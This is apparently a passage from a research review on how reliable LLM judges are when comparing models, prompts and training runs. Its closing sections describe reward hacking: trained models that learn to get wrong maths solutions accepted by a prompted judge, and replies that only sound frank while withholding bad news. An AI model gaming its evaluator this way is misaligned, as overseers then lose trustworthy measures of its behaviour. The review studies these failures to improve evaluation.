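The judge might recognise both blunt and gentle honesty less often in the new version because every reply now starts with a long disclaimer. If only the mix of blunt and gentle replies changes, the judge still recognises 90 per cent of the blunt ones and 50 per cent of the gentle ones, but many more of the replies are gentle.

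In both cases, the judged rate of honesty falls from 53 to 40 per cent. A study would wrongly conclude that the update made the model less honest and that the model now puts kindness first. Validation on the old version would have shown 88 per cent agreement, but agreement on the new version is only 75 per cent.

If the new version differs only in its mix of blunt and gentle replies, researchers can sort its replies into the two kinds and apply the error rates already measured for each. If the judge's error rates for each kind have changed, researchers can't work out the new ones from the old labels. The judged rates look the same in both cases, so someone has to label some of the new version's replies by hand to find out whether the error rates have changed.

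### A fixed judge and 35 coding agents

Software teams often use a fixed judge to decide whether a new version of an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) is better than the last. Li studied how often the judge's error differs between versions, using tasks with a record of success independent of the judge.

A judge can treat agents equally in two senses. It is conditionally non-differential if its errors depend only on the task and the true outcome, as in the earlier example of subtle and plain conflicts. It is marginally non-differential if its overall sensitivity and specificity are the same for both agents. Neither property implies the other. If a new version starts to solve tasks whose solutions are hard to recognise, the judge's overall sensitivity falls even though it treats the agents alike on every task. A judge can also favour an agent on some tasks and penalise it on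 others, yet have the same overall rates for both agents.

Li therefore splits the comparison error, which is the judged gap minus the true gap, into two parts. The task-mix part is the error we would expect if the judge treated each version's attempts like other agents' attempts at the same task with the same outcome. The rest is agent-specific. The split ignores style, so if a new version worded its honest replies more gently on the same requests, the resulting error would count as agent-specific, even if the judge treated all gentle replies alike.

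The main data come from 35 coding agents that run different models and settings in the same simple framework. Each agent tried to fix 250 real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and the projects' own tests determined whether each fix worked. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol judged the fixes without seeing the test results. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped returning verdicts before the end, so the main analysis excludes it. Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions in advance, which gives 60 comparisons across the three judges.

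All three judges ranked the 35 agents fairly well, with Kendall's taus of 0.71 to 0.79, but each accepted failed fixes from some agents more often than from others. Gemini accepted 7.5 per cent of one agent's failed fixes and 95 per cent of another's. On the same tasks, the judges accepted failed fixes from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. The pattern reappeared among eight agents built with another framework, OpenHands.

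In the comparisons between versions, the agent-specific part of the error averaged 6.4 points in size and the task-mix part 3.5. The two parts partly cancelled out, because the judges' general inaccuracy shrank real improvements while their leniency towards stronger agents exaggerated them. The total error averaged 3.8 points in size and reached 11.6 at most, and on average it favoured the newer version by 2.8 points. Unequal error rates had a statistically detectable effect in 32 of the 60 comparisons, compared with about 1 per cent of the time in simulations of a judge that treats agents alike on each task.

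Most conclusions about which version was better still held. The judge and the tests led to different conclusions in 11 of the 60 comparisons, fewer than in the simulations, and none was a significant reversal. In eight of the 11, the judge's scores showed a significant improvement but the tests were inconclusive. One change to the set-up of an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its success rate by 0.4 points, but when GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol were the judges, their scores showed gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points.

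It isn't clear why the judges were more lenient towards stronger agents. Stronger agents might describe failed work more persuasively, but the judges in the main study saw only the fixes. In a randomised experiment, Li also showed the judges the agent's closing message, which did not measurably increase how often they accepted failed fixes.

Two other datasets gave different results. In AgentRewardBench, where experts labelled 1,106 attempts by four web agents, all 15 automatic evaluators accepted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, by an average of 5.0 points. They accepted Llama 3.3's failures less often, by 6.7 points. But they reversed the order of two agents in only 4 of 90 comparisons. These evaluators were more likely to accept a failure on a task that other agents had solved, whereas the judges of the coding agents were less likely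 to. This makes it hard to predict which of a new model's replies will mislead a judge.

A single habit can affect how a judge compares two models, as with the customer-service agents that GPT-6 Sol ranked in the wrong order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate on retail tasks was 9.0 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's, but GPT-6 Sol put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead. The agents' instructions told them not to use a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, while GPT-4o broke it in 43 per cent of its successful ones. The official measure of success did not take this rule into account, but GPT-6 Sol cited it in almost a third of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations. A value judge could make a similar error if a new model adds a safety warning to every reply and the judge counts the warning as evidence that safety prevailed.

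These results all concern task success, and the coding results depend on tests that are sometimes wrong. A separate AI reviewer examined fixes that had failed the tests but that most of the judges had accepted, and it disputed the test result for 23 per cent of them. It did so about as often for weak agents as for strong ones, so faulty tests probably don't explain why the judges were more lenient towards stronger agents.

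### Reusing error rates from an older model

Researchers could try to correct a new model's judged rate with the sensitivity and specificity they measured on an older one. Solving the earlier formula for the true rate gives

p = (q − (1 − Sp)) / J

This correction works if the judge's error rates are the same for both models. If they aren't, the corrected rate is off by δ / J, where δ is the effect of unequal error rates from the earlier decomposition and J is the judge's Youden's J on the older model. Because J is below 1, this error is larger than δ.

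In the example of the updated model, the correction restores the old version's rate to the true 65 per cent but raises the new version's only from 40 to 49 per cent, so the false drop in honesty grows from 13 points to 16. When Li applied the correction to the coding agents, it made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse, and the average error rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The increase was so large partly because the judges' J was low, with medians of 0.19 to 0.38.

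In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that J can differ greatly between two models. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, its J was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B. On mathematics questions it was 0.52 and 0.40, a difference that could be due to chance. Using the judge's error rates on one model for both could reverse a comparison and make the wrong conclusion look statistically certain.

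### Shared mistakes

A judge may make the same mistakes as the model it judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing among the three wrong options. The overlap was larger between models from the same company and between more accurate models.

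The researchers then used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, with its own answers as the answer key, as Dorner and colleagues had done. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. If s is the share of joint mistakes on which both choose the same wrong answer, then

judged accuracy − true accuracy = s × (share both get wrong) − (share only the model gets right)

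Suppose the judge is right on 80 per cent of the questions and s is 0.6. A weaker model is right on 60 per cent, including 5 per cent that the judge gets wrong, and both are wrong on 15 per cent. The model gains 9 points (0.6 × 15) from shared mistakes and loses 5 where only the judge is wrong, for a score of 64. A stronger model is right on 90 per cent, including 14 per cent that the judge gets wrong, and both are wrong on 6 per cent. It gains 3.6 points (0.6 × 6) and loses 14, for a score of about 80. The true gap of 30 points shrinks to about 16.

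A company's models can therefore go from overrated to underrated as they overtake the judge, even if the judge never changes. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring the error separately for each pair of judge and model.

These judges only compared answers with their own answers, so the result applies to value coding mainly where a code depends on facts. The judges of the coding agents read the work itself and made the opposite error, favouring stronger agents. So we can't assume that a judge will either overrate or underrate a more capable model.

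### Preference for the judge's own family

A judge may also favour replies from models in its own family, or series. This is difficult to measure because those replies may be better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open-weight families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compare those families' replies to 194 prompts. No judge assessed its own replies.

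The researchers tested whether judges favour their own model family by taking one family's replies at a time and comparing the support from that family's judge with the support from the other three. Qwen's replies received 62.0 per cent support from Qwen's judge and 54.4 per cent from the others, while Yi's received 49.7 per cent from Yi's judge and 42.1 per cent from the others. All four judges favoured their own family on this measure, by 3.4 to 8.4 points, with an average of 6.7. The preference remained when the researchers controlled for human judgements of quality on a subset of the comparisons. A simpler measure, how much more often a judge chooses its own family's replies than those of other families, mostly reflects the quality of the replies. On that measure, Qwen's judge favoured its family by 16 points and Yi's had no preference, largely because Qwen's replies were the strongest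 and Yi's the weakest.

Familiarity may explain much of the judges' preference for replies from their own model family. The judges gave tokens (words or parts of words) in those replies about twice the probability they gave tokens in other replies. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated preference by 61 per cent, though that doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference.

Other evidence is mixed on whether judges favour models from their own family. In Li's analysis of web agents, a Claude judge marked Claude's failures as successes 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures, but a Llama judge marked Llama's as successes 7.9 points less often. Han and Kim also found that some judges favoured their own company's models and others didn't. Researchers therefore can't correct for this bias by subtracting a standard amount from the scores. Like other differences in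 what judges prefer, it may be weaker when the judges follow a codebook.

### Judges trained on older models' replies

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models trained specifically to act as judges stay accurate when better models appear. They used difficult mathematics problems with known answers. Each judge saw one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model and had to choose the correct one. The answers came from weaker, mostly older models, which solved 17 to 26 per cent of the problems, and from stronger, mostly newer ones, which solved 42 to 50 per cent.

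The researchers trained each of three judges in three ways. In all nine cases, a judge trained on the weaker models' answers was less accurate on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. When the judge was trained on the stronger models' answers instead, its accuracy on those answers improved every time, by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

The drop probably happened mainly because the first set of judges had never seen answers like the stronger models', not because those answers are harder to judge. Eight of the nine judges trained on the stronger models' answers did better on them than on the weaker models' answers. Further training on new answers also reduced the drop in the three old judges tested, by about half in one and by three quarters in the other two.

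The experiment shows that a judge's accuracy can fall when only the evaluated model changes and the questions stay the same. It doesn't show whether a judge would favour one model over another, because both answers in a pair came from the same model. The judges were also small, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, and each question had one correct answer. Deciding which value prevailed is a different task, and many value studies use larger models not specially trained as judges.

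### Which claims survive a new model?

None of these studies used human labels to measure how a value judge's bias differs between models, so the errors found in other tasks are only a rough guide. The largest error between two versions of a coding agent was 11.6 points, and GPT-6 Sol's error on the customer-service agents was almost 27 points. A new model that appears 40 points more honest than an old one probably is more honest, but a five-point gap could be due entirely to an ordinary difference in the judge's error between the two models.

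A smaller gap can be convincing if people have coded replies from both models and the judge's signed bias is similar on each. Comparing the biases takes a fair number of labels. If the judge miscodes 15 per cent of replies, the difference between the two biases has a standard error of about 11 points with 25 labelled replies from each model, and just under 3 points with 400 from each.

A pattern that appears in every model is also less likely to come from an error specific to one of them. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* reports that all ten models shifted towards Benevolence and Tradition in concrete conflicts, including the four on which no one had checked the judge. The judge could not have produced this result by misreading one new model, but it could have by overrating these two values in every model's replies to conflicts.

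Claims that an update slightly changed a model's values are the most vulnerable, because the update may have changed the model's wording too.

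## Does the validation carry over to new prompts?

Many value studies keep the model fixed, change the prompt and report how the model's priorities change. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* gave ten models a pressure prompt, which said that any delay would bring total failure and that they had to prioritize one value over the other immediately. Security scores were higher than under a neutral prompt in all ten models, by an average of 0.58 points on a six-point scale, and Hedonism scores were lower in all ten, by an average of 0.47.

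The students who checked that study's judge rated 150 replies, and the study reports their agreement only for all prompts together. The pressure prompt accounts for about one in eight of the study's questions, so a random sample of 150 would include about 19 replies to it, or roughly four ratings per value. The study subtracts the average score within each condition, which would correct for the judge scoring every value higher under pressure, but not for it scoring urgent language as concern for security.

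### How a prompt changes the judge's errors

A new prompt can change the judge's signed bias by changing how often the model is actually honest or how it words its replies.

If only the true rate changes, the measured effect is smaller than the true effect but has the same direction, as in the comparison between two models with equal error rates. A change in wording can produce a measured effect even when the true rate stays the same.

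Suppose a judge recognises 90 per cent of honest replies and wrongly marks 20 per cent of the others as honest. Under a neutral prompt, half of the replies are honest, and the judge marks 55 per cent as honest. Another prompt asks the model to be warm. Half of the replies are still honest, but they are worded more gently, and the judge recognises only 70 per cent of them. It now marks 45 per cent of all replies as honest, which looks like a ten-point drop in honesty.

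Prompts change the type of reply a model gives, and judges code some types less accurately than others. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models under 72 system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's message. The prompts included instructions to answer directly, to refuse, or to offer safe help, meaning a safe alternative to a harmful request. A small judge, Llama 3.1 8B, sorted the replies into six types. In a sample of 105 replies, it matched a human rater on 35 of the 38 that the rater coded as compliance, but on only 5 of the 27 that the rater coded as safe help. It coded 15 of the other 22 safe-help replies as compliance.

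The judge labelled 6.8 per cent of replies as safe help when the prompt asked for it, and 2.8 per cent when it didn't. If the judge finds only about one in five such replies, the true difference could be five times as large, and the judge would have counted most of the replies it missed as compliance. But the rater may have used the safe help label too freely. A later AI-assisted review found no visible refusal or limit in 7 of the 15 replies that the judge had coded as compliance.

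Human labels can also show that a judge's bias changes with the condition. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models distort facts that contradict what they learned in training. Nine models turned short lists of facts into sentences. Some lists were true, some were false because the researchers had swapped names or dates, and some were about fictional things. Judges scored how faithful each text was to its list on a scale from 1 to 5.

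The main judge, Kimi K3, scored texts based on false facts 0.05 points lower than texts based on true ones. But on the 648 texts that people also scored, its scores were higher than theirs by 0.35 points for true facts and only 0.16 for false ones. That difference of 0.19 is almost four times the effect. The human-scored sample contained a larger share of poor texts, so the judge's bias probably varied less between true and false facts in the full data, but it could still account for the whole effect. A second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, put the effect at 0.18 points. It was within one point of the human score on 81 per cent of texts, and the researchers could not have told from that figure that it exaggerated the effect.

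A higher correlation with human scores doesn't guarantee a better estimate of an effect either. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) rescored essays from a randomised trial of a reading programme with 5,494 pupils. With human scores, the programme's effect on writing about social studies was 0.44. With eight language models as scorers, the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model with the highest correlation with human scores, 0.73, gave a fairly low estimate, while the model whose estimate was closest to 0.44 had a correlation of 0.65. The trial compared lessons for children instead of prompts for a model, but in both cases the scores are used to estimate the difference between conditions.

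### Six prompts about things that don't exist

Crayton tested how a scorer's errors vary between prompts. Six models answered 180 questions about invented cities, films and scientists under six prompt conditions. One condition added a request to reconsider the answer, and another added an assertion that the film or city existed and a request to answer without hedging. An automatic scorer decided whether each reply made an unsupported claim about the invented subject. It used fixed rules for clear replies and sent ambiguous ones to a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The reference labels came from another language model, Mistral Large 3.

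Crayton summarises the scorer's accuracy with F1, a common measure for finding replies of one kind. If TP is the number of replies that the scorer flags correctly, FP the number it flags wrongly and FN the number it misses, then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is 1 for a perfect scorer, and it ignores the replies that the scorer correctly leaves unflagged. In a balanced sample of 288 replies, 48 for each prompt, the scorer flagged 120 correctly, flagged 18 wrongly and missed 4 that it should have flagged. Its F1 was 0.916, which most researchers would be happy with, but its mistakes were spread unevenly.

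| Prompt condition | Wrongly flagged, of replies without an unsupported claim | False-positive rate | Signed bias, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | 7 of 21 | 33.3% | +14.6 |
| Soft cue | 1 of 38 | 2.6% | −4.2 |
| Neutral (asks the model to reconsider) | 1 of 25 | 4.0% | +2.1 |
| Existence (permits a hypothetical answer) | 3 of 32 | 9.4% | +4.2 |
| Confidence (insists that the thing exists) | 5 of 28 | 17.9% | +10.4 |
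| Authority | 1 of 20 | 5.0% | +2.1 |

If these figures are accurate, the scorer would overstate the difference between Spontaneous and Soft cue by almost 19 points. But the counts are small, and the spread in false-positive rates was not statistically significant (p = 0.105). The sample was also too small to show that the rates are equal. Crayton estimates that detecting a ten-point difference between two prompts would take about 292 replies per prompt that contain no unsupported claim, and the audit had 20 to 38.

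A second audit directly measured how the scorer affected the comparisons, using labelled replies to four follow-up prompts for each of 300 combinations of model and question. One prompt, Certainty, only expressed confidence in the model's knowledge. Another, Existence and directness, told the model to assume that the thing existed and answer directly. A second language model, MiniMax M3, also labelled all 1,200 replies.

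| Difference in the rate of unsupported claims, in points | Automatic scorer | Main rater (95% interval) | Second rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty minus Neutral | +9.3 | +2.3 (−3.2 to +7.8) | +2.3 |
| Confidence minus Neutral | +11.3 | +7.0 (+2.1 to +11.8) | +10.7 |
| Confidence minus Existence and directness | −16.3 | −16.7 (−22.3 to −11.1) | −19.0 |

A study that used only the automatic scorer would have reported that expressing confidence in a model makes it invent more. In the main rater's labels, that effect was only 2.3 points, with an interval that includes zero. The scorer overstated the difference by 7.0 points, and this error was statistically significant (interval 1.3 to 12.8). The other two differences had the same sign with the scorer as with the rater's labels.

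No person labelled any of these replies, which is the study's main weakness. The two raters disagreed on less than 5 per cent of the 1,200 replies, but two language models can share a mistake. Changing seven of the main rater's 600 labels for Certainty and Neutral would erase the remaining 2.3 points, while erasing the 16.7 points would take 50 changes. The study therefore shows that two reasonable automatic methods can disagree about the effect of a prompt even when pooled accuracy looks excellent, but it doesn't show which method people would have agreed with.

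A different judge may have different weak spots. When Crayton had Claude Sonnet 5 rescore the 288 replies, 25 of the 26 it flagged under Spontaneous were correct, compared with 27 of 34 for the original scorer. Claude was least precise under Existence, where 16 of its 19 flags were correct.

### Representative audits and hard-case audits

The same scorer had an F1 of only 0.669 in another of Crayton's audits. That audit covered 550 replies and deliberately included many that were ambiguous or came from prompts that put pressure on the model. Under the Authority prompt, 63 per cent of the scorer's flags were correct in this hard sample, compared with 97 per cent in the balanced one.

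Both figures are correct, because the judge's accuracy depends on the mix of replies, as it did when the updated model wrote gentle replies more often. A validation set of replies to a neutral prompt will therefore overstate the judge's accuracy under a prompt that produces more mixed or evasive replies.

A hard sample can show how a judge fails, but not how often it fails across the study. It can also give a misleading comparison between prompts, even if every label is correct. The main rater found unsupported claims 25 points more often under Authority than under Existence in the balanced sample, but 5 points less often in the hard sample.

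Researchers can keep random samples separate from samples chosen to find the judge's mistakes. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) describes a judge that checks database queries written by a model. Two of the researchers relabelled 234 queries, mostly ones the judge had flagged, and found that 148 (63 per cent) were false alarms. That percentage is a poor guide to how often the judge is wrong in normal use, because the researchers had looked where they expected mistakes. They drew a separate random sample of 200 as a spot check. A value study could do the same, with a random sample from every prompt condition and an extra set of gentle refusals, half-truths and role-play to find out what confuses the judge.

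### Agreement after tuning the judge's prompt

Researchers often revise the judge's own prompt until the judge agrees better with their human labels. If they then report agreement on those same labels, the figure will be too high.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, gives an example from months of running agents that rewrite their own prompts to raise a judge's score. One judge rated code quality from 1 to 5. With a prompt tuned on 15 code directories, it gave exactly the reference score for 80 per cent of them. With the same prompt, it did so for only 51.9 per cent of the full set of 54. If the full set includes the 15 and the judge did equally well on them, it matched the reference score on only 16 of the other 39, or 41 per cent.

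Overfitting may not explain the whole drop. Engineers scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the rest, so the source of the reference labels changed along with the test items. The figures also come from single runs.

With 15 items, luck can produce 80 per cent agreement. Suppose someone tries 50 versions of a prompt, each of which agrees with the human label half the time on average. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one version agreed on 12 or more of the 15 items would be 59 per cent. Real revisions resemble one another, so the chance would be lower, but the best score would still tend to overstate that version's agreement with the human labels.

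A larger tuning set doesn't always prevent this. Kochelka and colleagues tuned their judge prompt with DeepSeek on 540 texts and reached a weighted kappa (which penalises large disagreements more than small ones) of 0.555. On 108 new texts, it fell to 0.350. With the same prompt, Kimi K3 scored 0.712 on the tuning texts and 0.711 on the new ones. The tuning had apparently fitted the prompt to DeepSeek's particular mistakes on the original 540 texts.

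Small gains in agreement may also be noise. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers and an AI agent revised a judge prompt about 50 times and raised kappa from 0.37 to 0.55. Rerunning an unchanged prompt could change kappa by about 0.13, so they tested one change at a time, checked revisions on additional items and ignored small gains.

A common safeguard is to split the labelled items into three parts. *AutoRefine* (2026) uses one part to find the judge's mistakes and suggest edits to its prompt, another to choose the best version, and a third to test that version. Every edit that adds a reason to fail an item must also add a reason to pass one, so that the judge doesn't gradually become stricter.

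Changing the judge prompt can greatly alter a judge's strictness with little effect on its accuracy. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, replacing a basic judge prompt with a long, detailed one lowered the rate of lenient verdicts from 81.3 to 52.4 per cent, although accuracy was similar across designs. If one prompt condition produces more borderline replies than another, a revised judge prompt can therefore change the measured effect even if overall agreement barely changes.

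Testing a judge on held-out replies doesn't show how well it will do on new prompts if those replies answer the same prompts as the replies used for tuning. A study of pressure could instead tune its judge on replies to the neutral prompt and save some labelled replies to the pressure prompt for the final test.

### Should the judge see the prompt?

Gupta and Tanwisuth showed their judge only the reply, so that it would code what the model did and not what the prompt had asked for. Kochelka and colleagues found some support for this precaution. When they told DeepSeek whether each list of facts was true, false or fictional, its scores rose by 0.15 points on average and its weighted kappa with people fell from 0.59 to 0.50. Scores rose most for false facts, by 0.25 points, and did not rise for true ones. Kimi K3's scores hardly changed.

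But some codes depend on the request. Without seeing it, a judge can't tell whether "the harbour scene is vivid" answers a question about the scene or avoids one about publishers. One compromise is to show the judge the user's request and any attached text, but hide the system prompt and the name of the condition. This works only if the study varies the system prompt. If the pressure is in the user's message, the judge has to see it, and human labels from each condition are the only way to find out whether seeing it affects the judge's codes.

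### When the prompt changes the question

Even perfect coding doesn't make responses comparable when their prompts allow different kinds of answers. Crayton's Existence prompt permits a hypothetical answer, so a model that describes an invented film may be doing what the prompt allows. Under the Neutral or Authority prompt, the same description would be an unsupported claim. In a matched comparison of 100 pairs, the main rater found unsupported claims 15 points more often under Authority than under Existence, and the interval excluded zero. Crayton still declined to treat this difference as an effect of pressure, because the two prompts set different standards for a good answer.

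The same problem arises with role-play. Suppose researchers test whether a role makes a model less honest. In the neutral prompt, the daughter asks whether a publisher would take her father's chapter. In the role-play prompt, she asks the model to play a shameless literary agent in a comedy sketch for his birthday, and the model announces that publishers will fight over the book. Human coders and the judge might all agree that this reply puts kindness before honesty. If the share of replies that put honesty first then falls from 60 to 10 per cent, the drop accurately describes what the replies say. But it isn't evidence that the model is more willing to deceive, because the daughter asked for a fiction and knows she is getting one.

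If the judge saw the role-play instruction, it might code the flattery as honest, since nobody is deceived, and the drop would disappear. But the study would still be comparing a sincere question with a request for a joke. A better test would keep the role-play without giving the model permission to lie. The model could play the agent in both conditions, and in one of them the father could step out of the sketch and ask whether he should really send the chapter to a publisher. Another option is to compare two sincere requests, one of which adds that the father is ill and will read the answer tonight. That detail makes it harder to be honest but doesn't permit the model to lie.

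The pressure prompt in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* also changes the task. The neutral prompt asks what the people in the scenario should do and why, so a model can suggest a compromise. The pressure prompt, headed as a commander's urgent update, requires a choice between two options and forbids compromise. The rise in Security might come from the urgency, the forced choice or the military tone. On one model, Qwen3-Max, the shifts were similar at three strengths of pressure (average correlation 0.835), so they probably don't depend on one exact wording. A calm prompt that forces the same choice would help show how much of the shift is due to urgency.

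Role prompts in the same study had a much larger effect. When the model played someone who favours a value, such as a security official, its replies scored an average of 2.46 points higher on that value than when it played the opposing role. A judge's bias would have to change enormously between prompts to produce a gap that large. But the gap measures how well a model argues for an assigned side, not the priority it would follow if a user sincerely asked for advice.

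## What happens when models are trained or selected on the judge's score?

The errors described so far arise without anyone trying to raise the judge's score. But companies also use judges to pick the best of several replies, to choose between versions of a model, and to train models. These uses all favour replies that the judge scores highly, whether or not they deserve it, so the agreement with human labels measured beforehand may no longer hold.

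### Choosing from a fixed pool

A high correlation does support selection under some conditions. Suppose a model has written 1,000 replies. People and a judge score each one, and the two sets of scores, measured in standard deviations from their means, are jointly normal with correlation ρ. The expected human score h of a reply with judge score j is then

E(h | j) = ρ × j

The highest of 1,000 normally distributed scores is, on average, about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. If ρ is 0.9, the reply with the highest judge score should therefore be about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean human score. Choosing by human score would reach 3.2, so choosing by judge score gives 90 per cent of the possible gain, and would give half if ρ were 0.5.

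The correlation has to be measured on the same kind of pool of replies that the judge will choose from. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 picked the best of four replies to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores across all replies, but at only 0.27 among replies to the same prompt. Some prompts get better replies than others from every model, which raises the overall correlation but doesn't help the judge choose between replies to one prompt. The judge's choices achieved 21 per cent of the possible gain over choosing at random.

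Landesberg also tested five judges on 500 of the prompts. Each judge captured a share of the possible gain close to its correlation within prompts, as the formula predicts. GPT-5.2 had a correlation of 0.70 within prompts and captured 69 per cent, while Llama 3.3 70B had 0.23 and captured 19 per cent. Adding a deliberately bad reply to each prompt in the main test raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling the other replies apart.

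The formula also assumes that the judge's errors are roughly normal, with no rare, very large ones. Suppose the judge has a correlation of 0.9 with people on most replies, but 2 replies in 1,000 contain something that makes the judge overrate them by six standard deviations of the human score. These replies lower the correlation only to about 0.87, and a validation set of 200 would contain none of them two times in three. But a pool of 1,000 will usually contain at least one, and the judge will usually pick it. The expected human score of the judge's choice then falls from 2.9 to below 1.

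Selecting between whole models can also create an apparent improvement. If a company trains 20 equally honest versions, and the judge's bias varies between them with a standard deviation of 3 points, the version the judge rates highest will appear 5 or 6 points more honest than it is.

### Why training is different

Selection from a fixed pool can only pick replies that already exist. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training on a judge's score, the model writes several replies to each request, the judge scores them, and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. After hundreds of rounds, the model may often write replies that were rare or absent when researchers measured the judge's agreement with people. A newer model not trained on the judge may also write unfamiliar replies, but its training has not steered it towards those the judge overrates.

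The table below includes replies that open with "I'll be frank with you" and then withhold the bad news. The judge codes all of these as honest, along with 95 per cent of honest replies and 5 per cent of openly kind ones.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Honest replies | 500 | 500 |
| Openly kind replies | 480 | 100 |
| Replies that only sound frank | 20 | 400 |
| Honesty prevailed, by human labels | 50% | 50% |
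| Honesty prevailed, by the judge | 52% | 88% |
| Agreement between judge and humans | 93% | 57% |

The judged rate rises by 36 points although the model has not become more honest. The judge still treats each kind of reply as it did before, but training has made a rare mistake common. A validation set of 200 replies from before training would have contained about four that only sound frank, and agreement would still have been about 93 per cent.

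### How the true score can fall

In the best-known experiment on this problem, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model, the gold model, in place of people because enough human labels would have been too expensive to collect. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, to predict the gold model's preferences, and then optimised language models against the proxies.

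They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n replies and the proxy picks one. To measure how far optimisation had gone, they used the KL divergence, a measure of how much the distribution of a model's replies has moved from where it started. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R changed as follows:

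Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the early improvement and β the later damage. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score follows a parabola. It rises until d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it with values up to 60,000. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, allowed higher gold scores.

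If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected gold score would always rise with the proxy score, though more slowly, as in the choice from the fixed pool of 1,000 replies. The gold score therefore fell because the proxy's errors had heavy tails, or because optimisation reached replies on which the proxy was systematically wrong.

More recent work connects the attainable gain to the amount of human data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that it grows roughly as

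√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the limit on KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation brings no more real improvement and may do harm. Data helps slowly, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the attainable gain by only about 40 per cent. The formula fitted their experiments closely, but these also used a large reward model in place of people.

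### Twelve models trained on a judge's verdict

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested judges that were prompted, as most value judges are, rather than trained as reward models. Wang trained two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to solve school mathematics problems. The reward came from a judge that assessed whether each solution was right, given the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. The judge stayed the same throughout training. The study used eight judges in 12 combinations of model and judge, with two to four training runs for each combination.

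Because the problems have known answers, Wang could check the judge's verdicts on 200 problems held out from training. The table shows five of the judges with the 0.5-billion-parameter model. AUC is the chance that the judge, before training, scored a randomly chosen correct solution higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Judge | AUC before training | Solutions the judge accepts | Solutions that are correct |
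|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.83 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |

The judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it. Average accuracy rose by no more than 4 points in any of the 12 combinations, and it fell sharply under the weaker judges.

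The training method worked, at least for the larger model. When Wang rewarded the 1.5-billion model for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points (95 per cent interval 1.3 to 9.6). The 0.5-billion model showed no clear gain even with this reward, so its lack of improvement under Qwen 2.5 7B may not be due to the judge. But it didn't lose accuracy either, so the large losses under the weaker judges probably came from the judges' scores.

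Training also changed the judge's error rates. Wang set each judge's cut-off so that it accepted 80 per cent of correct solutions before training. At that cut-off, Qwen 2.5 7B accepted 16 per cent of the 0.5-billion-parameter model's wrong solutions before training and 47 per cent late in training, so its specificity fell from 84 to 53 per cent. This pairing of judge and model was one of the two most robust in the study. Anyone who used the original specificity to correct the later scores would greatly overstate the model's accuracy.

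Judges that were more accurate before training were generally fooled less, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between AUC and how much they were fooled. But the interval is wide, from −0.94 to −0.14, and judges with similar accuracy could be fooled to different degrees. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B had nearly the same AUC, but by the later stages of training Llama accepted 76 per cent of wrong solutions and OLMo accepted 89 per cent.

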